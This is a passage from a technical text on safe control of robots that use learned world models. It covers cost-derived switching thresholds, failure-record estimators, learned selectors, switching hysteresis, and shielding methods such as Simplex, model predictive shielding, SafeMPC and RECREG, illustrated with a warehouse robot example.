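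Before relying on SPOWL's rule, a designer should measure the error of the cost critics directly. This requires two sets of simulated runs from each saved state, one that takes the planned action and then follows the policy, and one that follows the policy from the start. The designer can then compare the share of runs that end in a collision with the critics' estimates, discounting later collisions as the critics do. Small differences take many runs to detect. For the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a 4% collision risk from a 5% one, the designer needs about 6,700 runs per action.

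The measured error can then set a safety margin. If every cost estimate is within $\delta$ of the truth, a planned action is certain to be no riskier than the policy's only if its estimated cost is at least $2\delta$ lower. With $\delta=0.01$ and an estimate of 0.04 for the policy, the plan would need an estimate of 0.02 or less, so the plan in the earlier example, at 0.035, would no longer pass.

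## Switching by a threshold or a learned selector

SPOWL's rule picks the better of two actions even when both are dangerous. A threshold sets a minimum probability that the model is right. If the probability falls below that minimum, the controller uses a fallback, however high the plan's predicted return.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let $p$ be the probability that the prediction behind a plan is right, $C_{\text{fail}}$ the cost of acting on a wrong prediction, and $C_{\text{fb}}$ the cost of the fallback, such as the time lost by stopping. If the fallback always works, relying on the prediction is cheaper on average when

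$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{fail}}<C_{\text{fb}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>1-\frac{C_{\text{fb}}}{C_{\text{fail}}}.$$

If relying on a wrong prediction incurs a loss of 20 and using the fallback incurs a loss of 1, the robot should rely on the prediction only when $p$, the probability that it is correct, exceeds 0.95. At $p=0.97$, relying on the prediction has an expected loss of 0.6, so the robot should rely on it. At $p=0.90$, the expected loss is 2, twice that of the fallback.

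The probability and both costs must cover the same stretch of driving. If $p$ applies to a single decision and the robot makes ten decisions a second, $p = 0.95$ means a failure every two seconds on average.

Ensemble disagreement and residuals aren't probabilities, so the designer has to convert them by recording how often plans with a similar signal failed. This takes a lot of data when the threshold is high. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ exceeds 0.95, the designer needs 59 independent successes and no failures. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a stop, the threshold is 0.9999 and the designer needs about 30,000 successes.

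The rule also determines when to ignore an alarm. In the earlier false-alarm example, fewer than one alarm in 50 was real, so the plan is still right about 98% of the time after an alarm. With a penalty of 20 for a failure and 1 for using the fallback, the robot should carry on with the plan. It should switch only if the penalty for a failure is more than about 57 times the penalty for the fallback.

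A fallback can fail too. If it does so with probability $q$, at a cost of $C'_{\text{fail}}$, the condition becomes

$$p>1-\frac{C_{\text{fb}}+q\,C'_{\text{fail}}}{C_{\text{fail}}}.$$

If both kinds of failure carry a penalty of 20 and $q=0.03$, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.92. A worse fallback makes the controller rely on the model more but doesn't make the plan safer.

The two failures may differ in cost. Suppose the robot is on the wet floor, where it needs 2 m to stop, and a shelf is 1.5 m ahead. Braking cannot prevent a collision, but it reduces the impact speed from 2 m/s to 1 m/s and the impact energy to a quarter. If the collision cost falls in proportion to the energy, from 20 to 5, braking costs 6 in total and the robot should still brake unless $p$ exceeds 0.70.

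The designer must measure $q$ in the states that trigger the switch, because a fallback that rarely fails on dry, open floor may fail often in those states. A better response is to switch earlier, while the state is still recoverable.

### Learning where a planner's model fails

One way to estimate $p$ is to record where the model has failed before. *Learning Skills to Patch Plans Based on Inaccurate Models* (LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer, 2020) did this with a robot arm that fits children's puzzle pieces into their holes. The planner used a hand-built physics simulation instead of a learned world model. The simulation's predictions usually failed when a piece touched the edge of its hole, mainly because the cameras hadn't located the hole precisely enough.

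Training works as follows.

1. The arm follows the plan. After each movement, it compares its position and any contact with the prediction, allowing a larger error for a longer movement.
2. If the outcome lies outside the allowed range, the arm stops, and the system labels the state as a model failure. A person finishes the task by steering the arm from a keyboard.
3. A Gaussian process, which estimates a value at a new point from recorded points nearby, learns to predict where the model will fail. Its training labels are 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
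4. A model-free policy, called a skill, learns from the person's demonstrations.

The controller checks the whole plan before the arm moves. If any planned state has a predicted value above a threshold of 0.75, the planner moves the arm to a place from which the skill is likely to succeed. The skill then completes the task, with no switch back to the planner.

The planner alone inserted the piece completely in one of 21 trials. With the skill, it succeeded in 15 trials after five demonstrations and 19 after 20 demonstrations. A policy that imitated one demonstration of the whole transport and insertion succeeded in four. When the researchers put an obstacle in the way, the imitating policy hit it in 13 of 21 trials, while the planner hit it in two, both with and without the skill. The skill thus improved insertion but not obstacle avoidance, which the planner still handled.

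In a second task, the arm opened a door with a curved handle that the simulation represented as a plain rectangle. A fallback is needed only where the model's errors change the result. Here the planner succeeded in all ten trials without an unexpected outcome, so the system didn't learn a skill.

Some details would need to change on a safety-critical machine. LaGrassa and colleagues describe the 0.75 threshold as conservative, but a lower one would hand over to the skill in more places. If the predicted value is read as a failure probability, the cost rule would justify 0.75 only if a failure were a third worse than the handover. Their formula for fitting the Gaussian process also implies a default value of zero, so it would predict that the model works in states far from any recorded one. A cautious version would use a default of 1 where there is no data. The arm also learns where the model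 fails by letting it fail, which is acceptable when the arm is handling a puzzle piece but not when it could hit a person.

### Keeping a record of past predictions

*DreamLedger* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also estimates $p$ from past failures but keeps updating the estimate during operation. Whenever the planner relies on a prediction, the system stores it with the operating conditions, the region and how far ahead the prediction reaches. Once the sensors can observe the outcome, the system marks the prediction right or wrong. It discards mismatches that a sensing or localisation error could explain.

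For the warehouse robot, one category might be one-second predictions near the loading door in wet weather. If a category contains fewer than 25 outcomes, DreamLedger pools it with broader ones. A small statistical model then estimates $p$ from the success rate, the amount of evidence, and current signals such as the world model's confidence.

When $p$ is below the threshold, DreamLedger makes the planner rely on a shorter prediction or gather more observations, rather than handing control to a policy. A simulated quadrotor can move to a better viewpoint, creep forward through space that its sensors have confirmed is free, or probe by touch. A robot arm can move its camera or touch the object. These responses can resolve the uncertainty and add new outcomes to the record, but they take time, and a fast vehicle would first have to slow down.

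In one experiment, the quadrotor used a world model trained on little data. With a threshold of 0.75, DreamLedger reduced failed predictions from 50.3 to 19.3 per 20 flights, but 68% of flights reached the goal with or without it. Collisions averaged 9.9 per flight with DreamLedger and 9.1 without it, though the difference was highly uncertain. With the best-trained model, collisions averaged 15.5 per flight with DreamLedger and 9.5 without it. A designer therefore can't judge collision avoidance by counting failed predictions.

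### The matched-refusal test

A controller can reduce its number of failed predictions by rejecting more predictions. To test whether DreamLedger rejects the right ones, Li and colleagues compared it with a controller that rejects predictions at random and then uses the same fallback. They adjusted the random controller's rejection probability until both controllers rejected predictions at the same rate, then compared failures per prediction used.

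On a simulated task of pushing objects, the first ten repetitions gave an uncertain result, so the researchers fixed the analysis before running ten more. In the new repetitions, DreamLedger's failure rate was 4.8 percentage points lower than that of random refusal (95% interval 0.8 to 8.7). Over all 20 repetitions, the difference was 4.3 points. DreamLedger also completed 2.9 points more tasks in the new repetitions, but the interval for that difference included zero.

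Random refusal is an easy standard to beat, yet on a two-dimensional navigation task the advantage over it was only 0.3 points and statistically uncertain. A harder comparison was with a version that used the current signals but not the history. At the same refusal rate, this version had a failure rate 2.2 points higher but reached the goal 8 points more often. Whether to use the history therefore depends on how bad a failed prediction is compared with an unfinished task.

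A designer can start with a simpler estimator that calculates a success rate for each category as $(\text{successes}+1)/(\text{total}+2)$. With plenty of past outcomes, it did about as well as the full estimator. Its failure rate was 0.3 points lower, and it reached the goal 3 points less often. With few past outcomes, it led to far more rejected predictions and fewer completed tasks.

The researchers also executed a random share of the refused predictions in simulation to see how often they would have failed. At two of the tested thresholds, 31% to 34% of the refused predictions failed, compared with 17% to 21% of the accepted ones. When extra obstacles made one region harder to predict, the failure rate of refused predictions rose to between 50% and 77%. The refusals were therefore selective, although under normal conditions about two in three refused predictions would have been right.

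The record can make untried predictions look too safe, because it contains only predictions the robot acted on. For the quadrotor's weakest model, candidate predictions failed 10 percentage points more often than executed ones in the same category. With the best-trained model, the gap was 1 point. In an offline analysis for the weakest model, no threshold from 0.30 to 0.95 could keep failures below the 20% target once the record understated the failure rate of untried predictions by 5 points or more.

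### DreamLedger on a real robot

In the robot trials, an arm pushed four kinds of object towards a target. A prediction counted as wrong if the object ended more than 4 cm from the predicted position. In earlier trials, a look had added 4.0 s and a failed prediction 21.7 s, so the cost rule set the threshold at $1-4.0/21.7\approx0.816$.

| | DreamLedger | No refusals | Random refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
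| Tasks completed | 18 of 21 | 20 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Failed predictions used, per task | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0.86 |
| Probes per task | 3.24 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Time per task | 163 s | 117 s | 105 s |

DreamLedger had no measurable benefit in these trials. The trials don't show that it did harm either, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 18 and 21 completed tasks almost one time in four. They also don't repeat the matched-refusal test, because the random controller refused far fewer predictions.

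The fallback caused part of the trouble. At first, the arm's probe could stop before it reached a slippery object, and in two tasks the arm used all 14 allowed actions on probes. After the researchers made the probe push further, DreamLedger completed all 11 remaining tasks. The original threshold assumed that the fallback works and takes 4 s. Over the whole trial, DreamLedger's tasks took 46 s longer than those without refusals and included about three probes each, which works out to roughly 14 s per probe. Using 14 s instead of 4 s would lower the threshold to about 0.35, but the measured delay is very uncertain.

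The mechanism did respond to new evidence in the trials. The record for cylinders started at 52 correct predictions out of 52. In one task the next prediction was right, and then 12 in a row were wrong. The success rate fell to 53/65, or 0.815, just below the threshold, and DreamLedger refused the next prediction. By then the arm had only one action left, and it didn't finish the task.

A simple success rate reacts slowly after a long run of successes. After $n$ successes and no failures, the rate falls below a threshold $\tau$ only after more than $n(1/\tau-1)$ failures. With 1,000 past successes and a threshold of 0.95, that takes 53 failures. If the warehouse floor becomes wet for the first time, the robot can't wait that long. The designer could give recent outcomes more weight, or use a fast trigger such as the one-step residual alongside the success rate.

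### Training a selector

A controller can also learn by trial and error when to switch. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) train a small policy, the selector, to choose between a model-free policy and a planner. The fast model-free policy is the default, and the planner takes over when that policy seems unreliable, which is the reverse of SPOWL's fallback.

The model-free policy consists of four networks that learned to imitate the planner on half of the tasks, so the other half are unfamiliar to it. When actions are continuous, its uncertainty is the networks' disagreement about what to do, summed over the dimensions of the action:

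$$u(s)=\sum_{j}\operatorname{Var}_i\big[\mu_{i,j}(s)\big],$$

where $\mu_{i,j}(s)$ is component $j$ of the action proposed by network $i$. This measures doubt about the action, whereas the ensemble disagreement described earlier measures doubt about the next state.

The selector receives this uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, along with the same information from the previous three decisions. It doesn't receive the full state, because an unfamiliar state could mislead it just as it could mislead the policy. The selector then either lets the policy take one step or calls the planner for a short, medium or long plan, which the agent carries out to the end.

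Each action takes one unit of time, and planning takes half a unit per planned step, so making and carrying out a 15-step plan takes 22.5 units. Calling the planner saves time if the policy would need longer than that to make the same progress. Reinforcement learning trains the selector to minimise the total time, so nobody sets a threshold by hand.

The table compares the selector with controllers that always make the same choice.

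| Task | Selector | Best controller with a fixed choice | Policy alone | Selector's choices that used the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 24.3 | 44.7 (medium plans) | 133.0 | 44% |
| Fetch a key and open a door | 25.1 | 27.2 (medium plans) | 135.2 | 24% |
| Reach with a robot arm | 12.2 | 30.0 (long plans) | 132.4 | 77% |
| Cross a maze | 19.3 | 24.5 (long plans) | 56.2 | 51% |
| Navigate around objects | 39.6 | 41.2 (short plans) | 140.8 | 20% |

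The first three columns of figures give average time, so lower is better. The selector was fastest on all five tasks. Box pushing is the task closest to a safety problem, because a box pushed into the wrong corner can't be recovered. Removing the uncertainty input tripled the average time on that task to 73.9, and removing the earlier decisions raised it to 110.7.

These results depend on the planner having an accurate model, which Labiosa and Hanna acknowledge as a limitation. None of the selector's inputs measures model error directly. A selector trained with a reliable planner will learn to plan when the policy is uncertain, and it may keep doing so on a wet floor that the model wasn't trained on. The training objective also has no separate safety penalty. For the warehouse robot, the designer would have to add a collision penalty to the objective and include faulty models in training.

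In one experiment, the researchers added random disturbances to the actions, so that plans no longer went as predicted, and trained new selectors. Even with the smallest disturbance, the selectors chose the policy about 70% of the time, up from about 45%, and long plans about 5% of the time, down from about 20%. This suggests that selectors can learn to avoid an unreliable planner if its failures occur during training. With stronger disturbances, the policy's share fell slightly, probably because short plans were still useful on tasks the policy hadn't learned.

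### Which controller to trust in an unfamiliar state

The designs treat unfamiliar states differently. LaGrassa and colleagues switch from the planner to another controller where the planner's model fails, while Labiosa and Hanna switch to the planner where the policy is likely to fail. Both aim to use the controller that is more reliable in the current state.

The principle has a precedent in neuroscience. In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain has a planning system and a habit system, each of which estimates the value of each action and the uncertainty of that estimate. As *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* explains, the choice is based on the more certain system's estimate. Planning dominates early in learning because habits need a lot of experience. Later studies suggest that the direction of the switch can depend on the situation.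 In an experiment described in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, people planned more as a task became more complex, but relied on model-free learning when complexity and uncertainty were both high.

Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, apply the idea to four simulated agents that search a grid for a radio transmitter. Each agent counts how often the model's predictions and the model-free value estimates are nearly correct. If $k$ of $n$ recorded errors were close to zero, the reliability score is

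$$\chi=\frac{k(n+1)}{n-k}.$$

The agent then blends the two sets of values in proportion to their scores. A model with 90 good predictions out of 100 scores 909 and a model-free estimate with 80 out of 100 scores 404, so the model gets 69% of the weight. If the model starts to fail, the weight moves towards the model-free values.

The simulation is a weak test of that response. The grid's transitions are deterministic, so a stored transition stays correct unless something such as another agent gets in the way. Position and value errors are also on different scales. Shan and colleagues divide position errors by the largest possible distance in the grid, so a prediction that is one cell off has an error of about 0.02. They don't scale value errors, and a single reward can be 8 or 100. As they describe the method, they apply the same cut-off to both, which tends to make the model look more reliable.

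Labiosa and Hanna accept that learned world models are also limited by their training data, but say that these models generalise more robustly than reactive policies. They cite *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Young and others, which compares agents trained on a learned model's imagined transitions with agents that replay recorded ones. The comparison supports the view that models can generalise usefully, but it doesn't show which of two finished controllers is safer in an unfamiliar state.

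Whether to plan with the model or fall back on the policy also depends on what has changed. If someone moves the shelves, a model that receives the obstacle positions as input may still predict the robot's motion correctly, while a policy may have learned routes that are now blocked. If the floor is wet, the model's braking predictions are wrong. The policy may cope better if it learned to keep a wide margin, but it may also brake too late.

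The designer can decide which way to switch on a particular machine by running both controllers from the same starting states under each kind of change, in a simulator or among foam blocks. The hypothetical results below use 200 starting states per change.

| Change | Both succeed | Only the planner fails | Only the policy fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved shelves | 170 | 4 | 22 | 4 |
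| Wet floor | 90 | 38 | 12 | 60 |

With moved shelves, the planner fails 8 times and the policy 26 times, so the planner is the better choice. On the wet floor, the policy is better, with 72 failures to the planner's 98. But even a perfect selector would fail in the 60 cases where both fail, so the robot needs another response there, such as braking early.

The controller must also tell the changes apart while driving. A high one-step residual is evidence against the model, and disagreement between policy networks is evidence against the policy. If only one signal is high, the controller can use the component whose signal is low. If both are high, it should brake. The same experiment can test this rule, which fails if the policy networks all make the same error in an unfamiliar state and so still agree.

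### Preventing rapid switching

With a single threshold, the robot can switch between controllers many times a second. Suppose the estimated probability of failure is exactly at the 5% limit, and each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each reading is then equally likely to be above or below the limit, so if the readings are independent, the robot changes controller about five times a second.

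Switching like this can be more dangerous than using either controller alone. If the planner would pass a pillar on the left and the policy would pass it on the right, alternating between them cancels the steering and the robot drives straight at the pillar. Switching can also start without noise, because the fallback slows the robot, which lowers the signal, and the planner then takes over and accelerates until the signal rises and triggers the fallback again.

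The usual remedy is to use separate thresholds for entering and leaving the fallback. A switching cost can set the gap between them. Suppose the costs are again 20 and 1, and each change of controller costs another 0.5 because the robot moves less smoothly. Returning to the planner then pays only if

$$20\,(1-p)+0.5<1,$$

so $p$ must exceed 0.975. The controller enters the fallback when the estimated failure probability rises above 5% and returns when it falls below 2.5%. In the noisy example, a reading that low occurs about 0.6% of the time, so the robot stays in the fallback for about 16 s on average. The same calculation would also justify delaying the switch into the fallback, until $p$ drops below 0.925. A safety-critical machine should keep the stricter limit of 0.95, because delay uses up braking distance.

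A minimum holding time also prevents rapid switching. For example, after entering the fallback, the controller might stay there for at least a second, even if the signal drops immediately. The holding time should delay only the return to the planner. If the robot had to follow the planner for at least half a second, at full speed it could travel 1 m, its whole stopping distance on dry floor, before it was allowed to brake. A holding time for a learned policy mustn't block an emergency stop either.

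LaGrassa's arm can't switch back and forth because it never returns to the planner during a task. In Labiosa and Hanna's design, the agent must finish every plan it starts, so the holding time applies to the planner. With 0.1 s steps, a 15-step plan would commit the warehouse robot to that plan for 1.5 s, or 3 m of travel at full speed. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that future work could let the agent interrupt its plans.

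A low signal isn't always a good reason to return. Once the robot has stopped on the wet floor, the model correctly predicts that it will stay still, and the residual drops to almost zero. A controller that relies only on the residual would send the robot off at full speed again. It should restart slowly and test the braking prediction that failed. On dry floor, braking for a tenth of a second should slow the robot from 0.5 m/s to 0.3 m/s. If it is still moving at 0.4 m/s, the floor is still slippery, but at a starting speed of 0.5 m/s the robot can stop in about 13 cm even there.

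## Making sure the fallback can still prevent the failure

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving towards a shelf at 2 m/s and is 1.4 m away when its monitor correctly detects that the model is wrong. Processing the alarm and engaging the brakes take 0.3 s, so the robot travels another 0.6 m before it starts to slow down. It then has 0.8 m left but needs 1 m to stop, so it hits the shelf at $\sqrt{4-2\cdot2\cdot0.8}\approx0.9$ m/s. The state was already unrecoverable when the alarm came, even though the brakes worked.

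### Stopping distance and prediction error

At speed $v$ and braking rate $b$, the robot needs

$$d_{\text{stop}}=0.3\,v+\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 2 m/s on a dry floor, the stopping distance is 0.6 m + 1.0 m = 1.6 m. The stop takes 1.3 s, or 13 planning steps. A planner that relies on rollouts to detect the danger in time has to predict that far ahead. Its predicted position may be off by about 25 cm, according to the error recursion with a one-step error of 1 cm and a stretch factor of $L=1.1$.

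| Speed and floor | Stopping distance | Planning steps | Possible position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s, dry | 0.55 m | 8 | 11 cm |
| 1.5 m/s, dry | 1.01 m | 11 | 19 cm |
| 2 m/s, dry | 1.6 m | 13 | 25 cm |
| 2 m/s, wet | 2.6 m | 23 | 80 cm |

The planner has to predict far enough ahead for the robot to stop, but its predictions may not be reliable at that range. If the robot can tolerate an error of 10 cm, only the first seven predicted steps are accurate enough to use. Its speed limit is then 0.8 m/s, the highest speed from which it can stop within seven steps. Halving the one-step error extends the usable range to 11 steps and raises the limit to 1.6 m/s.

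Moving obstacles make the conflict worse. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, they cover almost 2 m during the 1.3 s stop, so the robot has to start reacting when they are about 3.6 m away.

The designer can avoid part of this conflict by using separate predictions for planning and for safety. A planner compares many manoeuvres, including ones the robot has rarely tried, but a recoverability check only has to predict what happens if the robot takes one more action and then brakes. The designer can measure braking directly, hundreds of times, on every floor surface in the building, and use the worst result instead of a learned rollout. The robot then has to drive more slowly. With 1.6 m of clear floor ahead, it may drive at 1.5 m/s instead of 2 m/s if the check always uses wet-floor braking.

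### Simplex and model predictive shielding

The Simplex architecture is an early design that pairs an untrusted controller with a trusted one. According to Crenshaw (2008), the design in Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, so that the system has the features of the first and the safety of the second.

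For example, a fast but unproven program sorts a list, and a simple test then checks whether the result is a correctly ordered version of the input. If it isn't, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the list again. A robot can't discard a bad result this way because it can't undo the 0.2 m it has just driven, so it has to check an action before taking it.

The Simplex guarantee holds only if the trusted controller and the switching rule are correct for the physical machine. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the system's dynamics so that the original design no longer works. A wet floor similarly changes how the robot brakes. An emergency stop verified for a stopping distance of 1.6 m then starts 1 m too late, even though its software has no fault.

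Model predictive shielding runs its check before every action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) defines a state as recoverable if the backup policy can drive the system from that state into an invariant set within $N$ steps without passing through an unsafe state. The invariant set contains states in which the backup policy can keep the system safe indefinitely, such as when it is standing still. At each decision, the shield does the following:

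1. It predicts the next state if the learned controller acts.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the simulation reaches the invariant set safely, the learned controller acts. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

For the robot, the shield has to check the next state, which is 0.2 m closer to the shelf at full speed, so it lets the planner continue only from at least 1.8 m away. At 1.7 m the shield brakes, because the robot can still stop from there but couldn't stop from 1.5 m, where it would be after one more step.

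Bastani proves safety by induction. If the current state is recoverable, the next state is too, because either the shield has checked the learned controller's action or the backup policy is following a path that already ends safely. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relies on the same two properties: every recoverable state is safe, and the backup policy never leaves the recoverable set.

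This proof assumes known, deterministic dynamics and accurate obstacle positions. If a learned world model replaced the simulator, the shield would be subject to the errors it is supposed to guard against. The check also takes time, and if it doesn't finish soon enough, Bastani's design can treat the state as unrecoverable, which is the safe default.

In the experiment, a cart had to move to the right while keeping a pole nearly upright. The researcher trained the learned policy on runs of 200 steps and then let it run for 1,000. With the shield, every state it visited over 100 runs was safe, whereas almost none were safe without it. When the shield's backup could only hold the pole still, the cart was equally safe but hardly moved, because it could never leave the invariant set. A better recovery policy therefore gives the main controller more freedom.

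### The robust version

Small random disturbances can invalidate the basic check. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) simulate the backup controller many times with random disturbances and fit a box around the states it reaches at each step. The learned controller may act only if no box contains an unsafe state and the last box lies inside the invariant set.

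The guarantee rests on a known model of the undisturbed system and a known distribution of disturbances. It also depends on the number of simulations. To show with probability $1-\delta$ that a box in $n$ dimensions contains a share $1-\epsilon$ of the states, Li and Bastani require

$$N\ge\frac{n\log(2eN/n)+\log(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

With four state variables, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.001$, the published formula requires about 630,000 simulations. Its derivation takes the VC dimension of boxes in $n$ dimensions, a measure of how flexibly they can fit data, to be $n$. The standard value is $2n$, which would nearly double the number of simulations. The experiments used 1,500, for which the published formula guarantees only $\epsilon\approx0.16$ per step. Over the 13 steps the robot takes to stop, this adds up to more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about the whole stop.

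A designer who only needs to know whether the fallback works from one state can count failures in simulated runs from that state, which takes much less computation. If about 690 runs finish without a failure, the designer can be 99.9% confident that the failure probability in the simulator is below 1%.

In 150 runs on each of three simulated tasks, the robust shield had no safety violations. The true violation rate on each task could be as high as about 2% at the 95% confidence level. The basic shield was only slightly safer than the learned policy alone, even though the disturbances were small. On the hardest task, the robust shield reduced the probability of reaching the goal by about 20%.

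Li and Bastani consider their method too slow for production systems. To speed it up, they compute the boxes once from a fixed starting state and estimate the invariant set from samples. They acknowledge that these shortcuts break the guarantee. Even without them, the theorem covers one step at a time. A large disturbance can occur on any step, so the risk accumulates over a long run.

### Keeping a verified return plan

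The shields described so far start from known dynamics. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) learns part of the dynamics while the system operates. Its controller, SafeMPC, combines a physics model with a Gaussian process that learns that model's error. SafeMPC requires every plan to include a return trajectory that ends in a known safe region, where a given backup controller can keep the system. If the planner later finds no acceptable new plan, the controller can follow the rest of the old return trajectory.

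SafeMPC predicts a region that should contain the true state. The region starts as a point and grows at each step because the Gaussian process is uncertain, the physics model stretches existing differences, and approximating both models over a whole region adds error. Its width therefore follows a worst-case version of the error recursion. If the predicted region becomes too wide to fit between the shelves or inside the safe region, the planner has to reject the plan. The controller can explore further only after collecting data that narrow the predicted region.

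The guarantee rests on how smooth the physics model's error is. If $g$ is the true error, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation that the Gaussian process predicts, Koller and colleagues use the bound

$$|\mu-g|\le\beta\sigma,\qquad \beta=B+4\lambda\sqrt{\gamma_n+1+\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ describes the measurement noise, $\gamma_n$ grows with the information that the data can provide, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The designer has to supply $B$, which limits how complex the unknown error can be. If $B is set too low, the predicted regions are too narrow, and the method gives no warning. The edge of a wet patch is a difficult case, because the braking rate changes from 2 to 1 m/s² within a few centimetres. A Gaussian process that assumes gradual changes may predict dry-floor braking on the wet side with little uncertainty.

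SafeMPC also needs a backup controller and a safe region that remain valid despite the model's error. Koller and colleagues say these are hard to find for general systems. The warehouse robot has easy ones, because it can stand still in an empty aisle. The published experiments used a simulated inverted pendulum.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses the same type of learned model for shielding. The shield checks whether the backup policy can, with high probability, bring the system back to an invariant set within $N$ steps. Its guarantee also depends on the uncertainty regions containing the true trajectory.

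### Learned recovery

Some machines have no simple emergency manoeuvre. A walking robot can't safely lock its joints mid-stride, for example, so its designer may have to train a recovery policy. Recovery RL learns one policy for the task, another for recovery, and a safety critic that estimates the risk of each proposed action. If the estimated risk is too high, the recovery policy acts instead. The protection therefore depends on the critic's accuracy, and Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) note in *RECREG* that the method has no explicit safety guarantees.

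Another objection in the RECREG paper is that Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of the combined system, which will continue to use the task policy. If that policy is unsafe, the critic may reject an action even though the recovery policy could easily prevent the failure. RECREG instead estimates the probability of failure if the backup policy takes over after the proposed action. At 3 m from a shelf, the robot can continue at full speed because it can still brake, whatever the planner would do later. SPOWL's cost critics also evaluate the task policy, so their estimates don't show whether an emergency stop would still work.

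RECREG limits the total risk by giving each decision a risk budget. If the operator accepts a 1% risk of failure over 1,000 decisions and divides it equally, each decision may add up to 0.001%. The shield executes the proposed action only if its estimated risk is within that budget. Goodall and Belardinelli call equal division overly conservative and describe a rule that subtracts only each step's immediate risk from the remaining budget.

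When the dynamics are unknown, the proof requires a model that misplaces at most $\epsilon'/H$ of the probability for any state and action, where $\epsilon'$ is no larger than the risk budget for the decision and $H$ is the number of steps within which a failure would show. With $H=13$ and $\epsilon'=0.00001$, that is less than one part in a million. The required number of visits to each state-action pair grows with $(H/\epsilon')^2$, which is about 1.7 trillion here and must still be multiplied by the number of states and other factors. The guarantee for a learned model is therefore practical only for small problems with generous risk budgets.

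Goodall and Belardinelli also compared RECREG with ProbShield, which is given the exact transition probabilities. The table shows safety as the share of episodes without a violation.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: return | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.978 | 0.93 |
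| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Mini Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety on one task, but by no more than the stated margin of error. When RECREG had to learn about the environment, it met the requirement on almost all of the small tasks. Most of the exceptions had larger state spaces.

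A version for image inputs uses DreamerV3's world model and a trained backup policy. On the Atari game Seaquest, it earned more reward than the other methods over five training runs, with a low rate of safety violations. One safety rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. To check an action, the method simulates the backup policy in the learned model and averages the predicted violations. If the model mispredicts the effect of a backup action such as braking, both the plan and the check that the backup policy can recover will be wrong.

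### Adjusting the safety estimate to observed errors

Cao and Bansal address this problem with the filter that kept the simulated car from colliding in the slippery zone. It uses a safety value $V(z)$, which is the worst safety margin the system will reach from latent state $z$ if it follows the safest available policy. A negative value means even this policy can't prevent a failure, so $V=0$ is the learned boundary of the recoverable states. The usual filter lets the task policy act if the predicted next state has a value above a small threshold, and otherwise switches to the safety policy.

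Both $V$ and the safety policy learn from rollouts of the world model. If the model underestimates how far the car moves, $V$ places the boundary too close to the obstacle. Cao and Bansal's filter therefore replaces $V$ with its lowest value within the radius $q$ that it sets from recent prediction errors:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le q_{t+1}}V(z).$$

The filter starts at the maximum radius while it has little data. After that, the radius is a percentile of the recorded errors, and the filter adjusts the percentile after every step:

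$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. The experiments used $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, so the radius starts out aiming for the 80th percentile. After a miss, $\alpha_t$ falls by 0.04 and the filter uses a higher percentile. After a success, $\alpha_t$ rises by 0.01.

If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.2, five misses in a row bring it to zero and set the radius to its maximum. The warehouse robot makes ten decisions a second, so this takes half a second, during which the robot travels 1 m at full speed. The radius can grow sooner, because new large errors also raise the percentiles.

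In a simulated test, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 3,000 runs, of which 1,286 had failed. In one example, a filter without adaptation intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to be saved. The adaptive filter intervened earlier, and the arm finished the task.

With only the model's ordinary errors, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the alternatives. The researchers then created larger errors by changing the time step of the model's predictions or delaying its observations by two or four steps. The adaptive filter had the highest success rate under these changes, but it left more tasks unfinished than before because the task policy had not been trained to resume after an intervention. UNISafe, the filter based on ensemble disagreement, had fewer failures than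 the adaptive filter but often left the arm stalled because it treated many ordinary situations as unfamiliar and therefore unsafe.

In the hardware experiment, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a run failed if the tomato landed elsewhere. The world model learned from 350 successful and 150 failed runs. For each of three conditions, the researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings with each of four filters, for 480 runs in total. They counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many successes it preserved.

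| Condition | Failed recordings rescued |
|---|---|
| Same kind of run as in training | All four filters rescued many |
| Tomato suddenly jerked out of the dustpan | The adaptive filter and UNISafe rescued many; the other two rescued few |
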